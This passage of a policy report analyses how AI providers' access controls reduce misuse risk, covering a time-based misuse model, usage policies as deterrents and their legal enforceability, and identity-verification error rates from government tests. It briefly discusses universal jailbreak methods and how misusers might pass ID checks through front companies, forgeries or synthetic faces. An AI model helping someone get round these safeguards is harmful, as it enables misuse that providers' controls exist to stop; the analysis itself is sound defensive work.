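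### The assumptions behind the time model

The approach deals with some of the earlier objections. Retries take time, so they are already in the total. The testers can choose their methods and tackle the easiest requests first, which makes them more like an adaptive opponent than a fixed series of trials would be. In return, Clymer and colleagues need six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false, without saying which, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative:

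1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but more slowly.
6. They aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

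The second assumption, that *a* is fixed, is particularly relevant to access controls because it means a usage policy or visible identity check gets no credit for deterring people from starting. That errs on the safe side. But fixing *a* can also understate the risk, since a more capable assistant could attract people who would never have tried without it.

Independence fails as soon as one person publishes a way past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate a case where a method that defeats the safeguards for any request suddenly becomes available. With their example inputs, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, which left enough time for a developer that responds within one month. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and say that a month would be too slow if the method let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They also say that their kind of argument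 is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

The fifth assumption describes an opponent who adapts little. A real novice might give up on the requests that the safeguards block and find those answers in a textbook. The measured delay would then be too long and the risk estimate too low. Letting testers start with the easiest requests offsets some of this error. The estimate accounts for money mainly through the testers' budget, although a person can save time by buying a ready-made account.

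The biggest uncertainty may be how much time attackers are willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues take this from a survey of experts, so the terrorism researchers' complaint applies here too, since specialists are guessing how determined some unknown people are. The paper describes its model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. But the guess is explicit, so a developer can check whether the conclusion still holds if attackers are much more patient.

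### Do other misuse models have a number for access controls?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent attempt to quantify AI misuse, leaves out access controls. It presents nine models of cyber attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The paper assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, which in LOPA is equivalent to giving every access control a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1.

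Their results are still useful for deciding where such a number would go. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time raised the estimated risk. All four factors contributed across the scenarios, including the number of actors and attempts, which gives reason to doubt that the number of attempts stays fixed. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, so a developer cannot simply assume that novices are the attackers to worry about.

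Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for one of the models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities. Part of this difference arises because a probability can't exceed 1. But the difference also suggests that claims to have reduced the number of attempts will be harder to support than claims about how often a check fails. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

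*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, reviews other approaches. One, by Wisakanto and colleagues, uses bands that span orders of magnitude, as LOPA does, and multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. The second probability would combine the effect of an access control with motive and opportunity. The companion paper also notes that there is little data on harm that can be directly linked to AI, which makes any such model hard to check against events.

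The assumption of complete access is less extreme than it sounds. Murray and colleagues justify it partly by pointing to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A misuser can also adapt by switching to one of these. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Once an open-weight model can do what the scenario requires, an identity check on the hosted model no longer prevents the harm, even if it blocks every misuser who applies.

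## Usage policies and terms of service as deterrents

Clymer and colleagues' model leaves out any deterrent effect of usage policies and terms of service, which nearly all AI providers have. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) surveyed 86 generative AI tools and found that all had online terms.

### What users agree to

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) effective from 20 November 2026 prohibits customers from using the company's models for terrorism, for developing or obtaining weapons, or for breaking into other people's systems. Customers also may not bypass the company's safeguards or run safety tests that it has not requested. Much of the list covers less dramatic conduct, such as academic dishonesty, real-money gambling and using outputs to train a competing model.

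Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about weapons. For example, it prohibits modifying a biological agent to make it more transmissible or more resistant to medical countermeasures. It also prohibits banned users from returning through a different account and anyone from reselling access without authorisation. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. It doesn't mention weapons by name, but it bans instructions for making illegal substances and content that facilitates terrorism.

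All three companies allow exceptions. OpenAI may grant them to specific partners, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for some government customers. Google's exceptions cover educational, scientific and artistic purposes, as well as cases where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. The same request can therefore break the rules for one customer but not another.

Accepting the rules takes almost no effort. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), people agree to the terms by using the service, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets the same condition for developers who use the Gemini API. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that Anthropic required new Claude users to accept its terms when they created an account.

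If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow down or limit the account, suspend it or close it. The warning appears to be a recent addition, based on ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), an outside record of changes to the policy. OpenAI mentions loss of access and unspecified "other penalties". According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page about enforcement, the company notifies the user after a confirmed violation and may impose restrictions after repeated ones. OpenAI and Google offer appeals.

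### A rule without a barrier

Usage policies and terms of service do not prevent anyone from sending a request. According to its record of policy changes, OpenAI once had a barrier as well as rules, because developers had to submit applications built on its models for review and wait for approval. In October 2022 it stopped making them wait, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications at all. It said it would monitor for violations instead.

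OpenAI's old review could in principle stop a harmful application before launch, if the reviewers recognised it. Once developers no longer had to wait for approval, the same prohibition could only influence what they chose to build, and any further effect depended on monitoring. OpenAI has since brought back prior approval, but only for businesses that give third parties direct access to its models.

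Some prohibitions have had no technical safeguard behind them. Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though the providers' terms prohibited using the models for professional advice.

The text of a policy can directly change only the number of misuse attempts. Monitoring, refusals and bans may stop an attempt later, but they are separate measures that would work the same way against someone who had never heard of the policy.

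### Three steps to deterrence

For a threatened penalty to put someone off, the person has to know the rule, expect to be caught and mind the consequences. Let *k* be the share of would-be misusers who know the rule, *d* the share of those who expect detection, and *p* the share of that remaining group who would give up because of the penalty. Then:

attempts with the policy = attempts without it × (1 − k × d × p)

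If all three shares are 80 per cent, the policy deters 51 per cent of people and roughly halves the number of attempts. To cut attempts tenfold, each share would have to be about 97 per cent. The formula is crude, because some people will scale back their plans instead of dropping them, but it shows how quickly the effect shrinks when one step is weak.

Users know little about the rules. Bakos and colleagues (2014), whom Newman and Sawicki cite, found that only 0.2 per cent of the internet users in a large sample clicked through to the terms. People who open them may not take much in. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked students to join a fictitious social network, and 98 per cent missed a clause that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

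Whether people read the terms matters less for the worst kinds of misuse, because a clause forbidding nerve agents only repeats what they already know. Reading matters more for rules that people wouldn't guess, such as OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing. These rules also differ between companies. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five large providers and found substantial variation. The people who study such clauses are probably the careful ones. Henderson and Lemley worry that the terms discourage good-faith research without impeding bad actors.

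It is harder to judge how likely users think they are to be caught. All three companies tell users that they monitor for violations, and Google describes automated scanning backed by human review, but none of their policies includes the odds of being caught. Some misuse also looks innocent. Henderson and Lemley point out that a phishing email can be identical to a harmless one, so a fraudster may reasonably doubt that anyone will notice.

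The threat of losing access may deter a company that has built its product on one model, but a ban is only a nuisance to someone who can easily open another account. Google can threaten a larger penalty than most providers because its restrictions may extend to the user's Google account, which for many people includes years of email. This added penalty deters only people who would be misusing the model from an account they value.

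Some people obey rules without fearing a penalty. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. For this reason, a usage policy may well influence a student tempted to cheat, but it is much less likely to influence someone who has already decided to hurt people.

### What experiments on warnings found

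Criminologists have tested warnings on people who were already doing something illegal online. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon and colleagues set up computers for intruders to attack, some of which displayed a warning once an intruder had got in. They ran one experiment with 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, and another with 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions.

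In a LOPA, this would leave the initiating-event frequency unchanged. Shortening intrusions could still be valuable, and the equivalent for an AI service might be a misuser who makes fewer harmful requests before leaving. The comparison is loose because these intruders had already broken into a computer when they saw the warning, so they were probably more committed than a curious chatbot user. The experiment also could not test whether a notice shown before the break-in would have kept newcomers away.

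*Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether telling people the rules deters them. Booters are services that, for a fee, flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling young people who looked for booters that such attacks are illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. The campaign was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused the difference.

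The adverts had two advantages over a usage policy behind a sign-up link. They reached people while they were looking for the service, and they came from an agency that could arrest them. A warning shown after a suspicious request to a chatbot would share the first advantage. Publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks in the same study. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with closures of booter websites, reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

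The largest fall was in web searches for images of child sexual abuse. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, reported that these searches dropped 67 per cent within a year after Google and Microsoft blocked search results and displayed warnings. Because the companies did both, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings.

Prichard and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of warning messages by using a decoy website that advertised "barely legal" pornography. They randomly assigned visitors to see a warning or none, and men who saw warnings about the legal risk were less likely to try to enter. Because the advertised material was not clearly illegal, these men may have been easier to deter than people seeking illegal images.

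A fall of a third is a reduction by a factor of 1.5, and a fall of 67 per cent is a reduction by a factor of 3. Both are well below a factor of ten, even though both involved real barriers as well as threats. A usage policy that people haven't read is unlikely to do better.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on an AI service. A provider could run one by showing a warning to a random half of the accounts that make a suspicious request, then comparing what the two halves do next. This would measure the effect of the warning, not of the policy, and would miss anyone the policy had deterred from signing up. It would also count people who moved to another provider as deterred.

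### What a court would enforce

A credible threat of legal action would make the penalty for breaking a provider's terms more serious, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that providers can make such a threat. When their article came out in 2025, no AI developer had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or a court order, and the only sanctions they knew of were some account suspensions.

Forming a contract with users is the easy part. American courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must actively accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted on a website. The "sign-in wrap", which ChatGPT used in 2025, falls between the two. It is a notice near the log-in button that using the service means accepting the terms. Henderson and Lemley accept that any provider could easily meet the requirements for forming a contract.

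Henderson and Lemley's main objection comes from copyright. They argue that model outputs and weights, the numbers that make up a model, mostly have no copyright protection. If so, a contract that stops people from copying them may be an attempt to recreate a right that Congress withheld. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, a doctrine called pre-emption. A federal judge in California accepted similar reasoning in 2024, when he rejected claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected and sold public posts.

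The objection is strongest against bans on training competing models. Rules against harmful use are more likely to withstand it because they concern the purpose of the use rather than the copying. If OpenAI sued a group for breach of contract for using ChatGPT in a disinformation campaign, it could argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to its business, and Henderson and Lemley think a court might agree. Even then, OpenAI would have to prove its losses, and it would have no contract claim against people who received the text from someone else.

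Computer-misuse law is a weaker deterrent than it used to be. For years, many American courts treated breaking a website's terms as exceeding authorised access, which is an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court narrowed that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and Henderson and Lemley conclude that breaking the terms of a service open to the public is no longer enough to violate the Act. Some scholars argue that tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards could still count as unauthorised access. Henderson and Lemley call that a stretch, since the user is only asking questions in a different way. They expect claims against people who bypass a log-in to have a better chance of success.

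Other writers give online terms more weight. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, argues that a website's terms bind an AI company that has scraped the pages containing them, because the company then has actual notice of them. By that reasoning, a user who clicked "I agree" would have notice too, but this doesn't answer the objections about pre-emption and proof of loss. *Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm* distinguishes terms and conditions, which are arguably more binding, from "acceptable use" policies, which it describes as vaguer and less enforceable. The distinction is weaker where the contract includes the policy, as it does for Google's Gemini interface.

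Newman and Sawicki are alarmed by how powerful the terms are. Many of the terms they surveyed cap the damages that users can claim, and about half require arbitration. This is compatible with Henderson and Lemley's scepticism, because a provider can rely on a clause limiting what it owes users whenever one complains, but a clause against misuse is useful in court only if the provider finds the misuser, sues and proves a loss.

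For the most serious scenarios, the legal dispute may not matter much. Someone planning a mass poisoning already faces a long prison sentence, so the risk of a contract claim adds very little deterrence. A state-backed team abroad has even less reason to worry about one. Better contract law would mainly influence identifiable businesses with money to lose. Henderson and Lemley suspect that providers would enforce their terms against competitors well before they enforced the rules on harmful use.

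They think the terms have some use. A corporate customer may comply to avoid a lawsuit, even one it would probably win, and the provider of a hosted model can enforce its rules by closing accounts, without going to court.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot see what they do or cut off their access. The licence can set the same terms as a usage policy, but the developer has almost no way to enforce them.

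Meta has cited its licence as a safeguard. When a US government agency asked in 2024 whether open models could harm people's rights and safety, Meta noted that the acceptable use policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses. People who download Llama from the official source have to accept the terms. But other people regularly upload copies of open models with the terms changed or missing, and anyone who gets such a copy may never have agreed to any terms.

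The legal threat is weaker as well. An ordinary open-source licence withdraws permission to use copyrighted material from anyone who breaks its conditions. If the weights have no copyright, as Henderson and Lemley believe, there may be no permission to withdraw. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled the system's ability to label its content as AI-generated. Revocation makes continued use unlawful under the Act but doesn't delete any copies.

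Licences for image generators such as Stable Diffusion have almost universally contained terms that would rule out sexual images of people without their consent, but users have regularly modified the models to make such images anyway. Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued over this. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue website operators, but to enforce state law, not the developers' licences.

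The licence did not stop determined users in these cases, but we can't tell how many others it discouraged because nobody knows how many people would have made such images without it. Still, a misuser who works through the three steps of deterrence would see that the developer is unlikely to detect them and that they have no account to lose. An analyst should assume no reduction in attempts unless there is evidence of one.

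### Where the effect goes in the calculation

Suppose a provider of a hosted model has good evidence that its policy halves the number of attempts. In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), this would lower the initiating-event frequency from, for instance, 40 attempts a year to 20. A factor of 2 is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it may well be lost to rounding in an analysis that works to the nearest power of ten.

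Even this modest reduction can mislead if the policy deters some attacker classes more than others. In the earlier invented case, an access check faces 1,000 novices and 10 organised criminals a year, with PFDs of 0.01 and 0.9. If the policy deters half of the novices and none of the criminals, total attempts fall from 1,010 to 510. An analyst who applied the old pooled PFD of 0.019 to the new total would expect about ten successes. The actual number would be 14, five by novices and nine by criminals, because the check would have stopped nearly all of the deterred novices anyway.

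The analyst also has to know whether the original frequency already includes the policy's effect. If the provider counted 40 attempts last year while its policy was in force, that count already excludes the people the policy deterred. Halving it to 20 to credit the policy would count the same deterrence twice.

A separate deduction for a usage policy is legitimate only if the frequency of misuse attempts was estimated for a world without the policy. Such figures will be hard to find for AI services. All 86 tools in Newman and Sawicki's survey had terms, so attempts recorded on any of them would already reflect any effect of those terms. An analyst could ask experts to estimate how many people would attempt misuse without the terms, but the reduction would then be as uncertain as their guess.

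A change to an existing policy is easier to assess, because the provider can compare attempts before and after. Only the difference between the old and new versions would earn credit, and only if the provider defined an attempt the same way throughout. A new prohibition can make previously allowed behaviour a violation, so recorded attempts may rise even if fewer people are trying to cause harm.

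## Identity verification and how its failure rate depends on the attacker

Identity verification is a better candidate for a protection layer than a usage policy, because it can turn people away, while a policy affects only those who choose to obey it. Testers can also measure its error rates, and the US government has published some of the results. But these rates describe how well a check recognises documents and faces, and many people who misuse AI don't need to fake either.

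### From a claimed name to an appeal

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out in detail how an identity check should work in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). NIST wrote them mainly for government services, so AI companies don't have to follow them, but a typical remote check goes through much the same steps:

1. The applicant claims an identity, usually a name, date of birth and address. The service establishes that these details point to one real person.
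2. The applicant photographs an identity document during the session. NIST requires the service to confirm that the document is physically there and that the image is not a doctored copy.
3. Software or a trained employee looks for signs of forgery, such as a mismatch between the printed text and the machine-readable strip. The service also compares the details with the issuing authority's records or another reliable source.
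4. The applicant takes a live selfie. A liveness test looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a living person and not at a photograph, mask or screen.
5. Software or an employee compares the selfie with the photograph on the document.
6. The service screens for fraud. For example, it may check whether the supposed applicant is dead or whether the same device has already opened many accounts. A know-your-customer (KYC) check would typically include sanctions lists too.
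7. The service approves the applicant, refuses, or asks for more evidence.
8. A refused applicant can complain, and a trained person may review the case.

NIST grades identity checks by the attacks they should withstand. Level 1 is meant to limit mass automated sign-ups and invented identities. Level 2 adds protection against targeted attacks, stolen documents and basic forgeries. Only level 3 is meant to withstand advanced forgery, and it requires the applicant to attend a session with a trained agent at a site the service controls. A check that people complete at home with a phone can't reach level 3, so by NIST's grading it isn't designed to stop a state-backed team.

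### Whom Anthropic asks for a passport

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot Claude for identification, using an outside company, Persona, to run the checks. *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (Help Net Security, 2026) described Anthropic as the first major chatbot provider to do this.

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users verify their identity with a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and Anthropic accepts documents from most countries. It refuses photocopies, digital licences, temporary paper documents, and student or employee cards, and may also ask for a live selfie. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic decides how long to keep them and can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal.

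Reports conflict on which Claude users must verify their identity. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* opened by saying that Claude users would soon need identification to use the service. Anthropic's help page describes checks for only "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks and other safety or compliance measures. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes a spokesperson who limited the checks further, to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse.

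Anthropic gave another explanation in June, when it changed its privacy policy, effective 8 July, to cover identity documents, selfies and facial geometry templates (numerical descriptions of a face). SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the change applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. The State of AI, a news site, adds that the requirement covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business or API customers.

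More recent reports suggest that some users are asked to verify their identity even when their accounts haven't been flagged. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, an October 2026 Russian article about users who lost their accounts after verification, says that Anthropic sends these requests after suspicious activity and sometimes as a spot check.

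These descriptions are compatible if the June statement described only one use of the check. The best-supported reading is that Anthropic checks selected consumer accounts, mostly on suspicion, and reserves the right to check others at random or before granting certain capabilities. It does not appear to have published how many accounts it checks or how many fail.

This selectivity has a large effect on the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Suppose monitoring flags half of all misusers, and the identity check then stops nine out of ten of those. The other half never see the check, so the PFD for all misusers is:

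0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

Even a perfect identity check would leave it at 0.5. The check also can't count as independent of the monitoring, because in this form it does nothing until the monitoring detects misuse. It is part of the response to that detection, much as the plant operator's action is part of the response to an alarm.

An identity check triggered by suspicion can still block a person without anyone else having to act, which makes it closer in that respect to the captive key than to the bar-code reader. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reports that users may be unable to send requests until they complete the check.

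### Companies and the people who own them

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that use its API. At the time, Singh reported in Business Standard that one identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days. The current rule in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* is stricter. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access.

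OpenAI now has separate checks for people (identity verification) and organisations (business verification), and some products require both. A business may have to provide its legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents, and show that the applicant has authority to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with business and tax registers and carry out what it calls compliance or risk screening. It also asks what the organisation does or what it plans to use the models for. This is the closest thing to a question about intent in either company's general check, but it relies on the applicant's own answer.

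A full know-your-customer (KYC) check would also establish who owns and controls the company. OpenAI's published requirements do not mention owners, although its risk screening might cover them. Without an ownership check, a front company with a valid registration and a willing director would match every record that OpenAI consults. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would detect a front company, because it exempts business accounts from its identity checks and its help page on those checks describes none for companies. Both providers may examine some customers more closely before giving them higher tiers of access.

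Applicants who fail OpenAI's check keep their existing access and miss only the products that require verification. If an ordinary account can do what a harm scenario requires, the check does not protect against that scenario, however accurate it is.

### What a passed check establishes

A successful check gives the provider good reason to believe that a particular person exists, holds a valid document and was in front of the camera, but it doesn't show what that person intends to do. NIST's identity guidelines explicitly exclude decisions about whether someone is suitable for a service.

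A first-time offender using genuine papers therefore passes a check that works perfectly. Suppose 100 people a year set out to misuse a model, and the provider checks everyone. Eighty of them have no record and show their own passports. The other twenty can't use their own names, perhaps because the provider has banned them, so they present forgeries. The check accepts every genuine passport and one forgery in ten:

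80 + 20 × 0.1 = 82 people get through

The PFD is 0.82, far above the 0.1 or less that a layer needs. Even if the provider bought a system that caught every forgery, the PFD would fall only to 0.80. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a large improvement in forgery detection that would barely reduce misuse.

The check may still deter people. *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, an analysis by the research company Forrester, lists deterrence among the expected benefits. It also predicts easier tracking of users' activity, which could make a later investigation more productive. If a person sees the request for a passport and gives up, an analyst could count them as deterred or as stopped by the check, but not as both.

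Anthropic could measure how many flagged users abandon the identity check, but the number would be hard to interpret because many honest people would also prefer not to hand over a passport. Forrester expects some users to move to providers without identity checks or to run a model on their own computers. People seeking to misuse a model can do the same, so a drop in attempts at one company may mean more attempts elsewhere.

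### Error rates in government tests

The best public evidence on the technical steps comes from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial systems separately on document checks, face matching and liveness detection. Vendors' own fraud statistics are less useful, because vendors can count only the forgeries they catch.

The table compares the results with the limits that NIST sets.

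| Error | NIST's limit | DHS results |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a forged document | 10% | Just under 5.7%, over 10% and 13.8% on three of seven systems |
| Rejecting a genuine document | 10% | 0.6% on one system, over 97% on another |
| Accepting a fake face shown to the camera | under 7% | 0%, 1.7% and 3.3% on three of 18 systems |
| Matching the wrong person | 0.01% | Acceptable on seven of 16 systems when the impostor was demographically similar |
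| Failing to match the right person | 1% | Over 50% on three of 16 systems |

Checking documents was the weakest step. The department used genuine licences and identity cards from Maryland and California, and forgeries obtained through a laboratory of its investigations branch. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries to meet the department's minimum standard. One of these five also rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents, which would have made it almost useless to honest customers, and it still accepted over a tenth of the forgeries.

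The best system met the department's stricter goal for forgeries and its minimum for genuine documents. A provider that used it could reasonably argue for a PFD of 0.1 against forgeries like those in the test. It would be much harder to justify that figure for every document the provider accepts. Anthropic takes documents from most countries, and a forger can choose which to imitate. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that the type of document, the state that issued it and the phone all affected accuracy in an earlier round of testing. The department withheld the document error rates from that round to avoid helping fraudsters, though an official called them "quite large".

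Face matching did much better. The test had 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum standards, and five met all the stricter goals. But on the median system, errors were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

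That comparison matters because an impostor is unlikely to pick a document at random. If a system just met NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000, an elevenfold increase would raise its false match rate to about one in 900. That is still strong protection against someone using a stranger's passport. It may not hold for siblings, which is why NIST tells services to train their staff on relatives and twins. The vendor Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 demographically similar comparisons, or one in 5,000, in the department's test, but this figure is self-reported.

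Liveness results varied more. Active systems ask the user to do something during the selfie, such as turning their head, while passive systems only analyse the image. Only three of six active systems and one of twelve passive systems met the minimum standard for rejecting fake faces, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One system accepted no fakes but rejected about 6 per cent of real users. A passive system from Paravision accepted 1.7 per cent of fakes and rejected under 0.5 per cent of real users, so accuracy does not always require more effort from the user.

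These tests provide little evidence about a newer kind of attack, in which someone feeds a synthetic face or altered document into the connection without showing it to the camera. NIST warns that every type of remote check is vulnerable to this in some way, and that live capture and liveness tests make it harder but do not stop every case. There seems to be no independent public error rate for these attacks comparable to the department's figures. NIST requires services to test their software against available forged media and give customers the results on request. An AI provider could therefore request the results from a vendor that claims to follow NIST's guidelines, though the public could not.

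DHS identified the systems only by code names. Persona isn't among the vendors named in these reports, so the results can't be used to estimate how well Anthropic's checks work. The results show the range in which a commercial system might fall, which is so wide that a provider would need test results for its own system.

### Why the steps do not multiply

Treating an identity check as several independent layers can overstate its strength. At NIST's limits, a forged document gets through one time in ten and a fake face about one time in fourteen. Multiplying these rates gives a combined failure rate of only 0.7%.

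This calculation applies only if the attacker has to defeat both steps and the failures are independent. If a forged document shows the applicant's own face, the selfie is genuine and the face matches, so the authenticity test is the only one of these steps that can reject the applicant, and the relevant PFD is 0.1. The authenticity test can't detect a stolen document, because the document is real, so the face match and liveness test have to reject the applicant. A person using their own genuine papers can pass even when every check works correctly.

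Retries raise the figures further. Anthropic allows several attempts because most failures come from problems such as a blurry photograph, and users who run out can contact its staff. The software may reject the same forgery each time, but a forger could try a different one. Nobody seems to have published a test that follows applicants through several attempts.

### Failure rates by attacker class

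The government tests sort attempts by the type of fake, not by who made it. The next table connects the tests to the attacker classes using four routes: a person's own genuine papers, somebody else's identity, a forged identity, and a front company. Each figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds once the person faces the check.

| Attacker class | Genuine papers | Borrowed identity | Forged identity | Front company |
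|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | 0.9 to 1 | about 0.001 with a stranger's document | under 0.06 to 0.14 if bought, no data if home-made | no data |
| Skilled individuals | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0.03 on three of the better liveness systems | under 0.06 to 0.14 | no data |
| Organised criminals | 0.9 to 1 | no data | under 0.06 to 0.14 | no data |
| State-backed teams | 0.9 to 1 if the country is accepted | no data | no data | no data |

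The first column uses the rate at which checks accept honest applicants, because the checks can't tell a misuser on this route from an honest applicant. A system at NIST's limits would accept at least 90 per cent of genuine documents and match at least 99 per cent of their owners, for a combined acceptance rate of about 0.89 before any liveness errors. Retries push this rate towards 1. A bad system could refuse far more people, but it would refuse honest customers as often as misusers.

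For borrowed identities, the novice's figure is rounded from the one-in-900 estimate for a demographically similar stranger. It assumes that the novice presents the document without trying to fake the owner's face. The skilled individual's range assumes an attempt to fake the face, and it comes from systems that did well. Most of the 18 liveness systems missed the department's standard, so a provider with an ordinary system should not use this range. Neither figure covers a willing owner, who would pass verification as an honest customer does, with the misuse beginning afterward.

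The forgery figures come from three of the seven document systems, plus the best one, whose rate must be below 5.7 per cent because it alone met the stricter goal. The worst of the seven may have a rate above 14 per cent. The department obtained its forgeries through investigators, so they may be closest to what criminals sell, but this is a guess. A novice who buys a forgery has the same chance of passing as the seller, while one who makes it at home probably has a lower chance, though the tests don't show how much lower.

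Nobody appears to have published error rates for business verification, so the last column is empty. The gap is serious because a well-funded group may well use a front company. Until a provider has tested its own process, an analyst should give the check no credit against a properly registered front company. State-backed teams have a similar advantage with personal documents, since a government can issue real ones under invented names.

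A misuser takes whichever route works best, so the cautious PFD for each class is the highest figure in its row, which is 0.9 or more for every class. The low figures matter only for people who can't use the route in the first column, mainly those whom the provider has already banned or would recognise from a list. For them, a well-tested check could justify a tenfold credit if the provider also closed the front-company route and dealt with willing accomplices.

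This makes the share of misusers with no record the most important unknown. If nine in ten have no record, even a check that identifies everyone correctly has a PFD of 0.9. The forgery tests that vendors compete in don't measure this share. A provider could learn more about it by checking how many of the people it has banned had verified under their real names.

### Wrongful refusals and stored faces

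Honest users bear most of the burden of identity checks. A check that just met NIST's limits could refuse 100 genuine documents out of 1,000 and then fail to match 9 of the remaining 900 people, wrongly refusing 109 people on the first try. If one applicant in 1,000 were a forger, the check would turn away more than a hundred honest people for each forger it caught. Retries and manual reviews would let many of these people through, but would also give forgers another chance.

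Providers handle this trade-off differently. Anthropic offers more attempts and then a contact form. OpenAI does not manually override results, and it allows retries or appeals only in some cases. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user was blocked by a mismatch in how the software read a document and learned that support staff could not reset the check. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but a provider that never makes exceptions will lock out some real people.

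Errors may also be more common for some groups. NIST allows a face-matching system to perform at most 25 per cent worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole. A system that wrongly rejects 0.6 per cent of people overall may therefore wrongly reject at most 0.75 per cent of any group. In the DHS test, most vendors had consistently low failure rates when extracting the photograph from the document, but a couple failed more often for some groups than for others.

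Some people can't begin an identity check, and NIST's examples include homeless people, older people, victims of identity theft and those displaced by disasters. NIST recommends that services let someone vouch for the applicant and provide trained referees who can consider other evidence. Anthropic's rule against digital licences and temporary documents makes its check harder to pass with forged documents but excludes people who have nothing else. Its page offers them a contact form and does not mention referees.

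Identity checks may also exclude legitimate users because of their nationality. The Insider describes a user living in New Zealand, where Claude is available, whose account Anthropic suspended immediately after he verified with a Russian passport. UA.News found similar complaints, but also reports of people who had passed using Russian driving licences. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, and its help page lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification. These reports come from the users themselves, and the reason for each ban is unclear. If the passport was the reason, the check wrongly excluded someone whose document and face were both genuine, an error the DHS tests would not record.

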